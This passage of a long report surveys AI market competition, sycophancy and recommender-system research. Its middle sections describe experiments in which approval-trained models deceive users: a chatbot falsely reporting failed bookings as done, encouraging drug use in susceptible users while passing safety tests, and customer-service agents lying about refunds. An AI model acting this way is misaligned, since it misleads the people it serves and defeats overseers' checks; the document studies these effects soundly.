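So far, market shares in AI have shifted too quickly for customers to be locked into one product. According to the analytics firm Similarweb, ChatGPT received about 87% of web visits to the main AI chatbots in January 2025 and about 65% a year later, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from about 6% to about 22%. Among businesses, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that OpenAI's share of spending on access to language models had fallen from 50% in late 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a stake in the comparison.

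Individual customers switch suppliers less often than these figures suggest. Menlo found that only 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. In a growing market, new customers and new spending can change suppliers' market shares even if most existing customers stay.

Fradkin found in the OpenRouter data that software developers often use several models at once. Consumers seem to do so less. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in *State of Consumer AI 2025* that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant. This could mean that switching is hard, or just that most people are satisfied with the assistant they have.

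Stored memory may make switching harder. In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. This benefit depends on the user's own history, whereas the benefit in Arthur's model depends on how many other people use the product. Suppose each month of use adds 0.1 units of value. After two years, a rival has to be 2.4 units better to win that user, but a new user will pick whichever product is better today. Memory can therefore keep long-standing users from switching even when rivals can still compete for new ones.

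Companies can also lower this barrier. In October 2025 Anthropic let paying users of its assistant Claude import memories from rival products and export their own. A copied list of facts and preferences is probably less useful than years of full conversations, but it saves a user from starting over with nothing.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to leave a supplier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A business that switched to one would therefore lose little capability, although it might still have to rebuild the software and habits it had developed around its old model.

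### Lock-in to a product and lock-in to a trait

All of these figures concern movement between products, but a harmful trait can persist however often customers switch. If every assistant flatters its users, a customer who switches subscriptions will still be flattered. Open-weight models don't automatically help, because developers can copy a leading model's manner along with its abilities, for example by training on its answers.

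Competition policy usually looks for high market shares and obstacles to switching. A regulator looking for a trait that all products share would have to measure that trait across the market and check whether customers can buy a version without it. If every product flattered customers equally, the selection term of the Price equation would be zero, and customers could not choose a more honest product until somebody introduced one.

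An entrant could offer a less flattering AI product quite cheaply by adapting an open-weight model. If few people bought it, the reason might be that customers like flattery. That would be continuing demand rather than lock-in, because customers could switch whenever they changed their minds. The remedy would then be to inform customers or regulate the product, since making it easier to switch would achieve little.

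People are locked into a trait only if they can't give it up when they want to. A company that has dismissed its experienced staff can change AI suppliers in a week, but it may need years to train people who can do the work without AI. It could therefore be free to choose any AI but still locked into relying on AI. If its competitors had done the same, there would be few experienced people left to hire. Testing how well people still do the work with the AI switched off would reveal this kind of dependence, but looking at market shares or at tools for moving a user's memory would not.

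## Experiments that train models to win approval

Researchers who model markets usually assume that a harmful trait wins customers, then calculate how far it spreads. Training experiments can test that assumption. In these experiments, researchers reward a language model when an audience prefers its answer, without ever telling it to deceive anyone, and check how its answers change.

### Pitches, campaign statements and posts

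In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win approval. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to win people over while staying true to the product description, biography or article.

El and Zou had a model write two sales pitches for each of 1,024 products. Twenty simulated shoppers, all played by GPT-4o-mini from character sketches, then picked the pitch they would buy from. El and Zou discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to write more like the other, which is a small version of selection by demand. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' comments.

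GPT-4o then looked for harmful content in what the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | With text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
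| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, but most of the rates are low. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, and the count changed by a few each time GPT-4o judged the pitches again. If a seller published a million pitches, the same rise would mean about 5,000 more misleading ones. The "disinformation" label is broad because it covers any number that is missing from the source. For example, one post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

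Harm did not consistently increase with success. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different Llama runs. In the run with the 6.3% gain, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% in a run that brought almost no extra sales, and Llama's posts won more likes while containing fewer invented numbers. Training for approval often increased deception, but it is unclear whether the deception earned the approval.

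El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again learned to win approval, but only some harmful behaviors increased. Misrepresentation and populist language rose by an average of 18% and 19%, respectively, while disinformation in campaign statements stayed level and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Models learn different behavior from different audiences, so one artificial audience is an unreliable guide to a real market.

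El and Zou showed 38 real people pairs of product descriptions that Llama had written before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%. But GPT-4o had flagged only 2.6% of that model's pitches as misleading, so the 49 pairs in the test probably included just one or two flagged pitches. People evidently liked the new style, but the test can't show whether they would also reward a false claim.

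### Users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also uses, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, simulated users rated their conversations with Llama-3-8B, and training made the answers they liked more likely and the ones they disliked less likely. One chatbot had a ticket-booking tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it themselves, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded it for doing so.

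The model learned this even when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. It identified those users from cues in their background information and gave everyone else proper advice. In the main version, the background information included hints that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model, so a firm that relied on them would have missed the harm. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

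The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that users who reward harm can shape what the model does even when they are rare. It doesn't measure how common such people are, because the researchers designed the users.

A chatbot often can't tell what a user wants to hear. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other Reddit users had already judged who was at fault. The original model sided with 34% of the posters who were at fault. That share rose by three or four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and hardly changed when the training users included none.

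The trained model distinguished between posters who were and weren't at fault as well as before, but it sided with both groups more often. Asking for honesty didn't measurably reduce this increase. The share of at-fault posters it sided with rose by 11 points among those who asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request.

When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it targeted particular users, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment. It sided with at least 96% of those who wanted validation and became stricter with everyone else who was at fault. The harm therefore falls on a few users when the model can see what each one wants, and spreads to all users when it can't. The second case matters more for the claim about demand, because a minority's taste then changes the product that everybody uses.

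Zhang and colleagues also tested six usable models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six sided with them more often than the models they were trained from. In the most extreme case, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. The six models also differ from their originals in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

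### When buyers see the result

El and Zou's shoppers never receive the product, so they can't return it, write a bad review or go elsewhere next time. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes when buyers learn the outcome. A simulated customer wanted a particular feature, such as a television with an 8K screen, and had to rely on advice from a chatbot that knew the features of three products.

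When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot to maximize customers' satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose, but the value customers got fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to falsely claim that televisions had 8K screens. The researchers then showed customers a simulated outcome of their decision before asking for a rating. Training on these later ratings raised both satisfaction and value.

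In a test with 200 people, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 right after the conversation, and the other scored 3.69. Once people learned whether the product met their needs, the first chatbot's score fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 23% with the other.

Real firms get some of this later feedback from returns, reviews and repeat purchases, so El and Zou's design probably exaggerates how profitable false claims about a gadget would be. The feedback helps less with harms that buyers don't notice, such as a gradual loss of judgment.

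### Newer models and real listeners

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in conversations about 707 political issues. Training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. This is the best evidence that the trade-off occurs with real people as well as simulated audiences, although the participants were taking part in a study, not choosing a product to keep using.

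Commercial pressure affects newer models very unevenly. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models worked as customer-service agents for companies that preferred not to give customers what they were owed, such as a refund. Nobody told the models to lie. The test counted a lie only if the model had already correctly stated, in answer to a neutral question, what the customer was entitled to. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases.

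The incentive in this test came from a written instruction, so the test doesn't show how training on sales would affect the honest models. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, rewarding a model for serving the company did not significantly increase lying, and training for honesty reduced it.

The simulated customers remembered earlier dealings and lost trust when they caught a lie. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to initially distrustful customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to initially trusting ones. The researchers wrote the rules for how these customers behave, but the pattern is plausible because customers are less likely to check what a firm tells them if it has a good reputation, even though that reputation also gives the firm something to lose.

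### Attempts to remove the effect

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared several remedies in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and earned a reward for making a simulated juror more confident that the defendant was guilty. With a stubborn juror, 100 steps of training increased invented claims from about one per case to more than six.

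Telling the model which tactics were unacceptable and training it beforehand on honest examples each helped at first, but the benefit faded as training for persuasion continued. When trained to recognise invented evidence, the model became almost perfect at it but still used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics.

Subtracting points for each such tactic worked better, cutting their number by more than half. But it also limited the gain in persuasiveness, which for the smaller model was 27%, compared with about 75% when only persuasion counted. Honest examples from a stronger model improved the trade-off without removing it. A firm that used the penalty could therefore lose sales to a less careful rival.

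Remedies can also make the harm harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them. For the therapy chatbot, they filled up to three-quarters of the training data with examples of safe behaviour. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests.

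*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces flattery to people's preferences themselves, not to mistakes in predicting them, so better predictions would not remove it. A developer that can reliably detect undue agreement can penalise it, but it is unclear whether the model would keep the other benefits of training on people's preferences.

Meta's teams ran into similar problems with real users. Nie and colleagues decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, partly because these ratings, like heart reactions, favour friendly farewells. They still use the predictions to help rank candidate answers, which gives users' approval a weaker influence. Han and colleagues found that their predictor of heart reactions sometimes penalised the model for rightly refusing a request, and relied on a separate safety score to counteract this. Both teams caught these effects because they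 looked at the answers as well as the ratings.

### Whether a habit of persuasion is a goal

Training a model to win approval can make its output deceptive even if no one tells it to deceive. It is less clear whether the resulting models lack goals. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes between "behavioral deception", which the training process or statistical patterns produce, and deception by a system pursuing an outcome.

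Wei and colleagues asked their models whether claims that the models had invented were true. Sometimes a model recognised the claim as false, which suggests that it could have known better when it made the claim. In other cases it accepted its own invention as real evidence, which suggests that it was misleading people without lying to them. This became more common with further training.

Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it also showed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. This looks like planning, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

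A goal-directed system changes its actions when obstacles appear. The booking chatbot developed a substitute for lying when the filter interfered, but only over many rounds of training that reinforced whatever answers users liked. A stricter test of goal-directedness would be to block a trained model's usual tactic in a new conversation, with no further training, and check whether it finds another way to win approval.

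Even a model that passed this test might only be pursuing a goal that its owner had set, since El and Zou asked their models to persuade, and so did Wei and colleagues. The goal would be the model's own if it kept seeking approval when nobody wanted it to. Zhang and colleagues' model comes closest to this, because it sided with people who had asked for the truth. But it had become more willing to agree with everyone, which doesn't require a plan.

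## Experiments on whether people choose products that harm them

Most of the audiences in those training experiments were simulated, so the results can't show what real customers like. Demand favours a harmful trait only if people prefer a product that leaves them worse off. Randomised experiments can test both whether people prefer the product and whether it harms them. If chance decides who gets which version, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the product rather than from the kind of person who picked it.

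### Advice after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) first measured how often 11 leading language models approve of what a user has done. On 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. They also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit forum posts about conflicts, although the forum's users had judged the writer to be in the wrong every time. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the top human reply said visitors there should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's good intentions and criticised the park.

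Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the forum's conflicts and read a single reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds talking with GPT-4o about a real quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's conduct as either justified or unjustified, and they assigned each person one version at random.

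After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had received an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

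People also preferred the approving model. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their chances of using it again 13% higher. That last figure is a stated intention, so it doesn't mean that 13% more of them would have come back. People trusted the advice less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments seem to show both that people prefer a flattering model and that it harms them, but the comparison makes the result look stronger than it is. The critical model condemned everyone it talked to, including people who may have done nothing wrong, so the experiments don't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. The harm measured in the live experiment is also uncertain, because nobody knew who had been at fault, and some people in the critical group may have convinced themselves to make apologies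 they didn't owe. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### How much flattery people want

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. 54.6% said they would like to continue with the agreeable one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Almost half of the participants did not choose the agreeable chatbot, so there is a large market for alternatives.

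The harm looks smaller when the agreeable chatbot is compared with a neutral version rather than a critical one. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral version. They spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with the agreeable chatbot about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than those who talked to the neutral one. These results suggest that the critical model produced part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found, but they are not a failed replication, because Cheng and colleagues asked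 different questions.

Two other teams made an ordinary assistant more flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. One was ordinary, one put accuracy first and two were flattering. In one experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with the assistant, and in the other, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept disputing the model's answers, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they did not rate the two flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and the quality of the finished emails did not differ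 significantly between versions. Each version had only about 50 users per experiment, so the experiments could have missed small differences.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment large enough to detect small differences. Each of the 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, they were randomly assigned to talk to nobody, to an ordinary chatbot, or to one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. The extra flattery lowered people's ratings by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment on a five-point scale. About 65% of the time, people wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. Extra flattery reduced that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, while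 replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised it by 5.6 percentage points. A firm with a better model could therefore flatter its users a little too much or too little and still win them.

The ordinary chatbot also improved people's decisions, even though 62% of the arguments it raised supported what they were already inclined to do. On average, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot, and errors on questions with a correct answer fell by 0.12 standard deviations. People apparently learned something from the opposing arguments. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% thought the chatbot would drive people further apart. Extra flattery removed most of the chatbot's benefit but did not make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that flattery may do more damage where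 a person's identity or ego is at stake, as it often is in a quarrel with a friend.

People seem to want about as much flattery as current assistants give them. If so, customer demand would make blunt products more flattering and fawning ones less so, until they settled somewhere in between. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no clear upward trend in flattery since 2024, which is consistent with this. But a stable level can still be harmful. The ordinary assistant in Naveed and Fain's test was wrong about 40% of the time when a user kept arguing with it.

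### Whether people notice

Customers could reject flattery if they recognised it, and they can recognise it when asked. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones, which is a very large difference for a psychology experiment.

People busy with a task are much worse at noticing sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) describes novices who worked on technical problems with a more and a less sycophantic chatbot. They mostly failed to notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant did worse with the flattering chatbot and blamed their own irrelevant questions. Another had a mistaken theory about the problem and rated the less flattering chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed with that theory. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people called the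 approving model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

Checking an AI's facts may not protect users, because true information can still reinforce a mistake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths studied people who were trying to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Suppose the rule is "any rising sequence" and a user guesses "even numbers that go up by two". If an assistant offers 8, 10, 12, the example fits the rule but can't show the user that the guess is wrong. In the experiment, sycophantic AI made people less likely to find the rule and more confident in their guesses. People who saw random examples of the rule did better, because some of the examples contradicted their guesses.

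### Wanting a product more and liking it less

All of these preferences come from short periods of use, and people may tire of a chatbot that charmed them at first. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user by adding a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to the internal activity of the model Llama-3.1-70B in larger or smaller amounts. The five resulting versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and told stories about itself. They randomly assigned each person to one version.

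After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had grown tired of the relationship-seeking versions and used to the cold ones. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. But over the month people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had used those versions also became about 6 points out of 100 more interested in having an AI companion in future.

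Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, since addicts can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Across all versions of the AI, about 23% of participants came to want it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person followed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. When the conversations were also about emotional subjects instead of politics, it was one more person for every 11.

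This result comes closest of any in these trials to showing demand for a product that people have stopped enjoying, but "wanting" here mostly means reported sadness, which rose largely in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. The experiment also fixed how often they talked to it, so it can't show whether they would have paid for more. To test behaviour, Kirk and colleagues let people spend extra time saying goodbye at the end. About 44% did, but people given the warm versions, taken together, were no more likely to do so than people given the cold ones.

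The month of warm conversation neither helped nor harmed people measurably. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way. People who discussed emotional subjects ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics, a very small difference. The main downside may therefore be that people could have spent the time on something better.

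As with flattery, people preferred a moderate amount of warmth. The most popular level was 0.5 on a scale where 1 was the warmest version. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, and models had been getting warmer for two years. Based on these figures, firms that follow demand still have a reason to make their products warmer, at least until they reach 0.5.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and subject (personal, impersonal or free choice). People used the expressive voice longest, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for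 text.

The more engaging product, ChatGPT with an expressive voice, did not appear more harmful than the text version. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than those with text, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 points on a five-point scale. However, comparing people with equal use could hide some harm if an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking for longer.

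Heavy users in the same trial were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their levels of each at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so a bad month may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than going without.

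### Minutes that people would rather not spend

Social media offers better evidence that people use a product more than they think they should. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with more than 2,000 smartphone users to estimate how much social media use comes from poor self-control. They temporarily paid some people to cut down, and those people continued to use social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The economists also offered a tool for limiting future screen time, which is useful only to people who expect to use their apps more than they want to. Many participants adopted it and then used their phones much less.

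Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which implies that most use has other causes. The estimate assumes that people's earlier plans reflect their interests better than their choices in the moment. This is reasonable for most addictions, but someone who watches more videos on Friday than they planned on Monday may have had a hard week rather than poor self-control.

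If one version of an app adds ten minutes that users enjoy and another adds ten that they regret, a firm that runs an A/B test on time spent will score the two versions equally. The popularity of the limit-setting tool shows some demand for a remedy. But Allcott and colleagues found that people were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so those who most need such a tool may not look for it.

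### When everyone would rather leave together

A product can also make its users worse off even when they have perfect self-control and know exactly what they are choosing. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) describe products that people use only because others do, and that they would prefer did not exist. They tested the idea on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The figures here come from their 2026 policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*.

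The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to give up an app for four weeks while everyone else kept it. The answers could have real consequences, because the researchers drew a price at random and could offer it to a student whose answer implied accepting it. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. About 90% of users put a positive value on the app, which a firm or an economist would normally take as proof that the app benefits its users.

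In the second question, students learned that the researchers would also ask the other participants at their university to leave the app. Expecting fewer people on it, users wanted less money to give it up, $39 for TikTok and $37 for Instagram. Finally, the researchers asked students how much they would value having all participants at the university, themselves included, leave together. The average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 for this, and the average Instagram user $6.

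The three answers make it possible to rank four situations. In the table, zero is the value of the present situation, in which everyone uses the app.

| Situation for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the app | $0 | $0 |
| One student leaves alone | −$55 | −$47 |
| Everyone leaves | +$24 | +$6 |
| Everyone leaves except one student | about +$63 | about +$43 |

The last row is the value of leaving together plus the value of having the app when fewer others do ($24 + $39 for TikTok). This sum is probably too high, because the second question implied that only some of the others would leave.

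The average student is better off using TikTok whether or not other students use it. Leaving makes that student $55 worse off if everyone else stays, and staying is still worth up to $39 if everyone else leaves. Yet the student is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when nobody does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person makes their own best choice and everyone ends up worse off than if they had all chosen differently. A promise to quit together would not solve it unless somebody enforced it, because each student would be tempted to reinstall the app.

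The table also shows how other students' use of the app increases demand for it. A student without TikTok on a campus full of users is $79 worse off than on a campus where nobody has it. Joining reduces that loss by $55, to $24. The firm sees a customer who values the product at $55, but much of that value is relief from a problem caused by the product's other customers. Among users who wished the app would disappear from their social circle, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users said fear of missing out was their main reason for using it.

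Users differed widely around these averages. 60% of TikTok users placed a positive value on the joint exit, compared with 46% of Instagram users. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, so some people who would welcome a four-week break don't want to abolish the app. All the participants were college students, who may fear being left out more than older people do.

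The trap depends on customers making life worse for people who don't use the product, and some popular products don't have this effect. Only 5% of the students wanted a world without Maps, the navigation app the researchers included for comparison. An assistant that answers private questions is probably more like Maps than like TikTok. But a student may use AI to write essays because classmates do, even if they believe everyone would learn more without it, and a firm may automate for a similar reason. Researchers could find out how many AI users are in this position by asking how much they would need to be paid to stop while others continue, and how much they would pay for everyone to stop.

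## Evidence from recommender systems

Firms have been adjusting recommender systems to customers' measured choices for far longer than they have chatbots. A typical recommender system predicts how each user will respond to each item and puts the most promising items first. If selection by demand can do serious harm without goal-directed AI, some of that harm should have appeared in recommender systems.

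Social media platforms earn most of their money from advertisers, so they want to keep users entertained. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this aim is too general to determine which post a particular user should see next. Engineers replace it with a measurable proxy, which they have had to change several times.

### From ratings to surveys

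Early recommender systems predicted ratings. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix ran a contest with a $1 million prize for software that predicted customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own. But many people don't bother to rate films, while a website can record every click.

YouTube used to rank its suggested videos by clicks. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* likened this to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flicked to it. Ranking by clicks rewarded misleading titles and sexualised preview pictures, even if viewers left as soon as the video started. On 15 March 2012, a team that included the engineer Cristos Goodrow made watch time the deciding measure instead. Business Insider reported that views plummeted, but just as many people visited the site, and by May the average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier.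 In Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on Why Views Are a Bad Metric*, Goodrow compares the recommender to a rocket booster, which takes a product off course very quickly if it points the wrong way.

Watch time was also a flawed measure because, as YouTube explained, people may watch something for a long time and not feel good about it afterwards (Social Media Today, *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work*). YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and now tries to increase the watch time that viewers consider valuable.

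Viewers' satisfaction can be a poor guide to what YouTube should recommend. Goodrow (2021), in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, gives the example of someone who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube adopted watch time and surveys to measure more accurately what viewers wanted. It now also reduces recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, even when viewers want them.

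Facebook changed its target in January 2018, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He said posts from businesses and the media were crowding out posts from friends and family. The new target gave more weight to comments and reactions, which hostile posts also attract. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about political opponents drew more engagement on both Facebook and Twitter, although the data could not show how much the platforms' algorithms contributed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that Facebook reduced political content in 2021 and stopped recommending political groups, and that users also saw less news.

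The newest recommenders can generate an item instead of choosing one that already exists. According to *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024), they could worsen filter bubbles, in which people see few views that differ from their own, or help counter them. In terms of the Price equation, these recommenders add variation, because a feed is no longer limited to the most engaging thing somebody has already posted.

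### Learning from behaviour the system has influenced

A recommender learns from people's clicks, but people can click only on what it shows them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), by Jiang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, models a system that chooses items based on a user's past reactions, while the user's interests change in response to those items. Jiang and colleagues call this loop degenerate if the user's interests move without limit away from where they started. They worked out conditions under which this happens, then simulated the loop with several standard learning algorithms.

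A simplified, invented example shows how the loop works. A user clicks on 52% of the politics videos she sees and 50% of the cooking videos, and each video she sees raises her click rate for that subject by 0.2 percentage points. A system that always shows the subject with the higher rate will show only politics. After 100 videos, her click rate is 72% for politics and still 50% for cooking. The system's data now correctly show a strong preference for politics, but the system created most of that preference. If it had shown each subject half the time, both rates would have risen by 10 points and the gap would still be 2 points.

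*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020) reports that random exploration of a large pool of items slows this kind of narrowing. But exploration can also reduce clicks. In the example, the mixed feed gets about 56 clicks from the 100 videos and the politics feed about 62, so a firm that ranks by clicks would choose the politics feed.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger and colleagues, examines when a learning system gains from changing its users. A system can predict clicks more accurately by understanding users better or by making them more predictable. If it is scored on each prediction separately, it may behave as if the second option did not exist. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to use that option hidden, and show that a change in the training method can lead the system to act on it. One such change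 is adding an outer process that compares several learners over a longer period and copies the most successful.

A/B testing is also an outer process of this kind. If one version of a feed narrows people's tastes and so brings them back more often, a long enough test will favour it, even though neither the engineers nor the software planned to change anybody's tastes. Slow harms that a short test would miss have time to appear in a test that runs for months, but if the firm measures only engagement, slow influence on users also has time to raise engagement. The simulations show that this can happen, but not how strongly real feeds change real people.

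### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of 806 people's Twitter timelines in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which version each came from.

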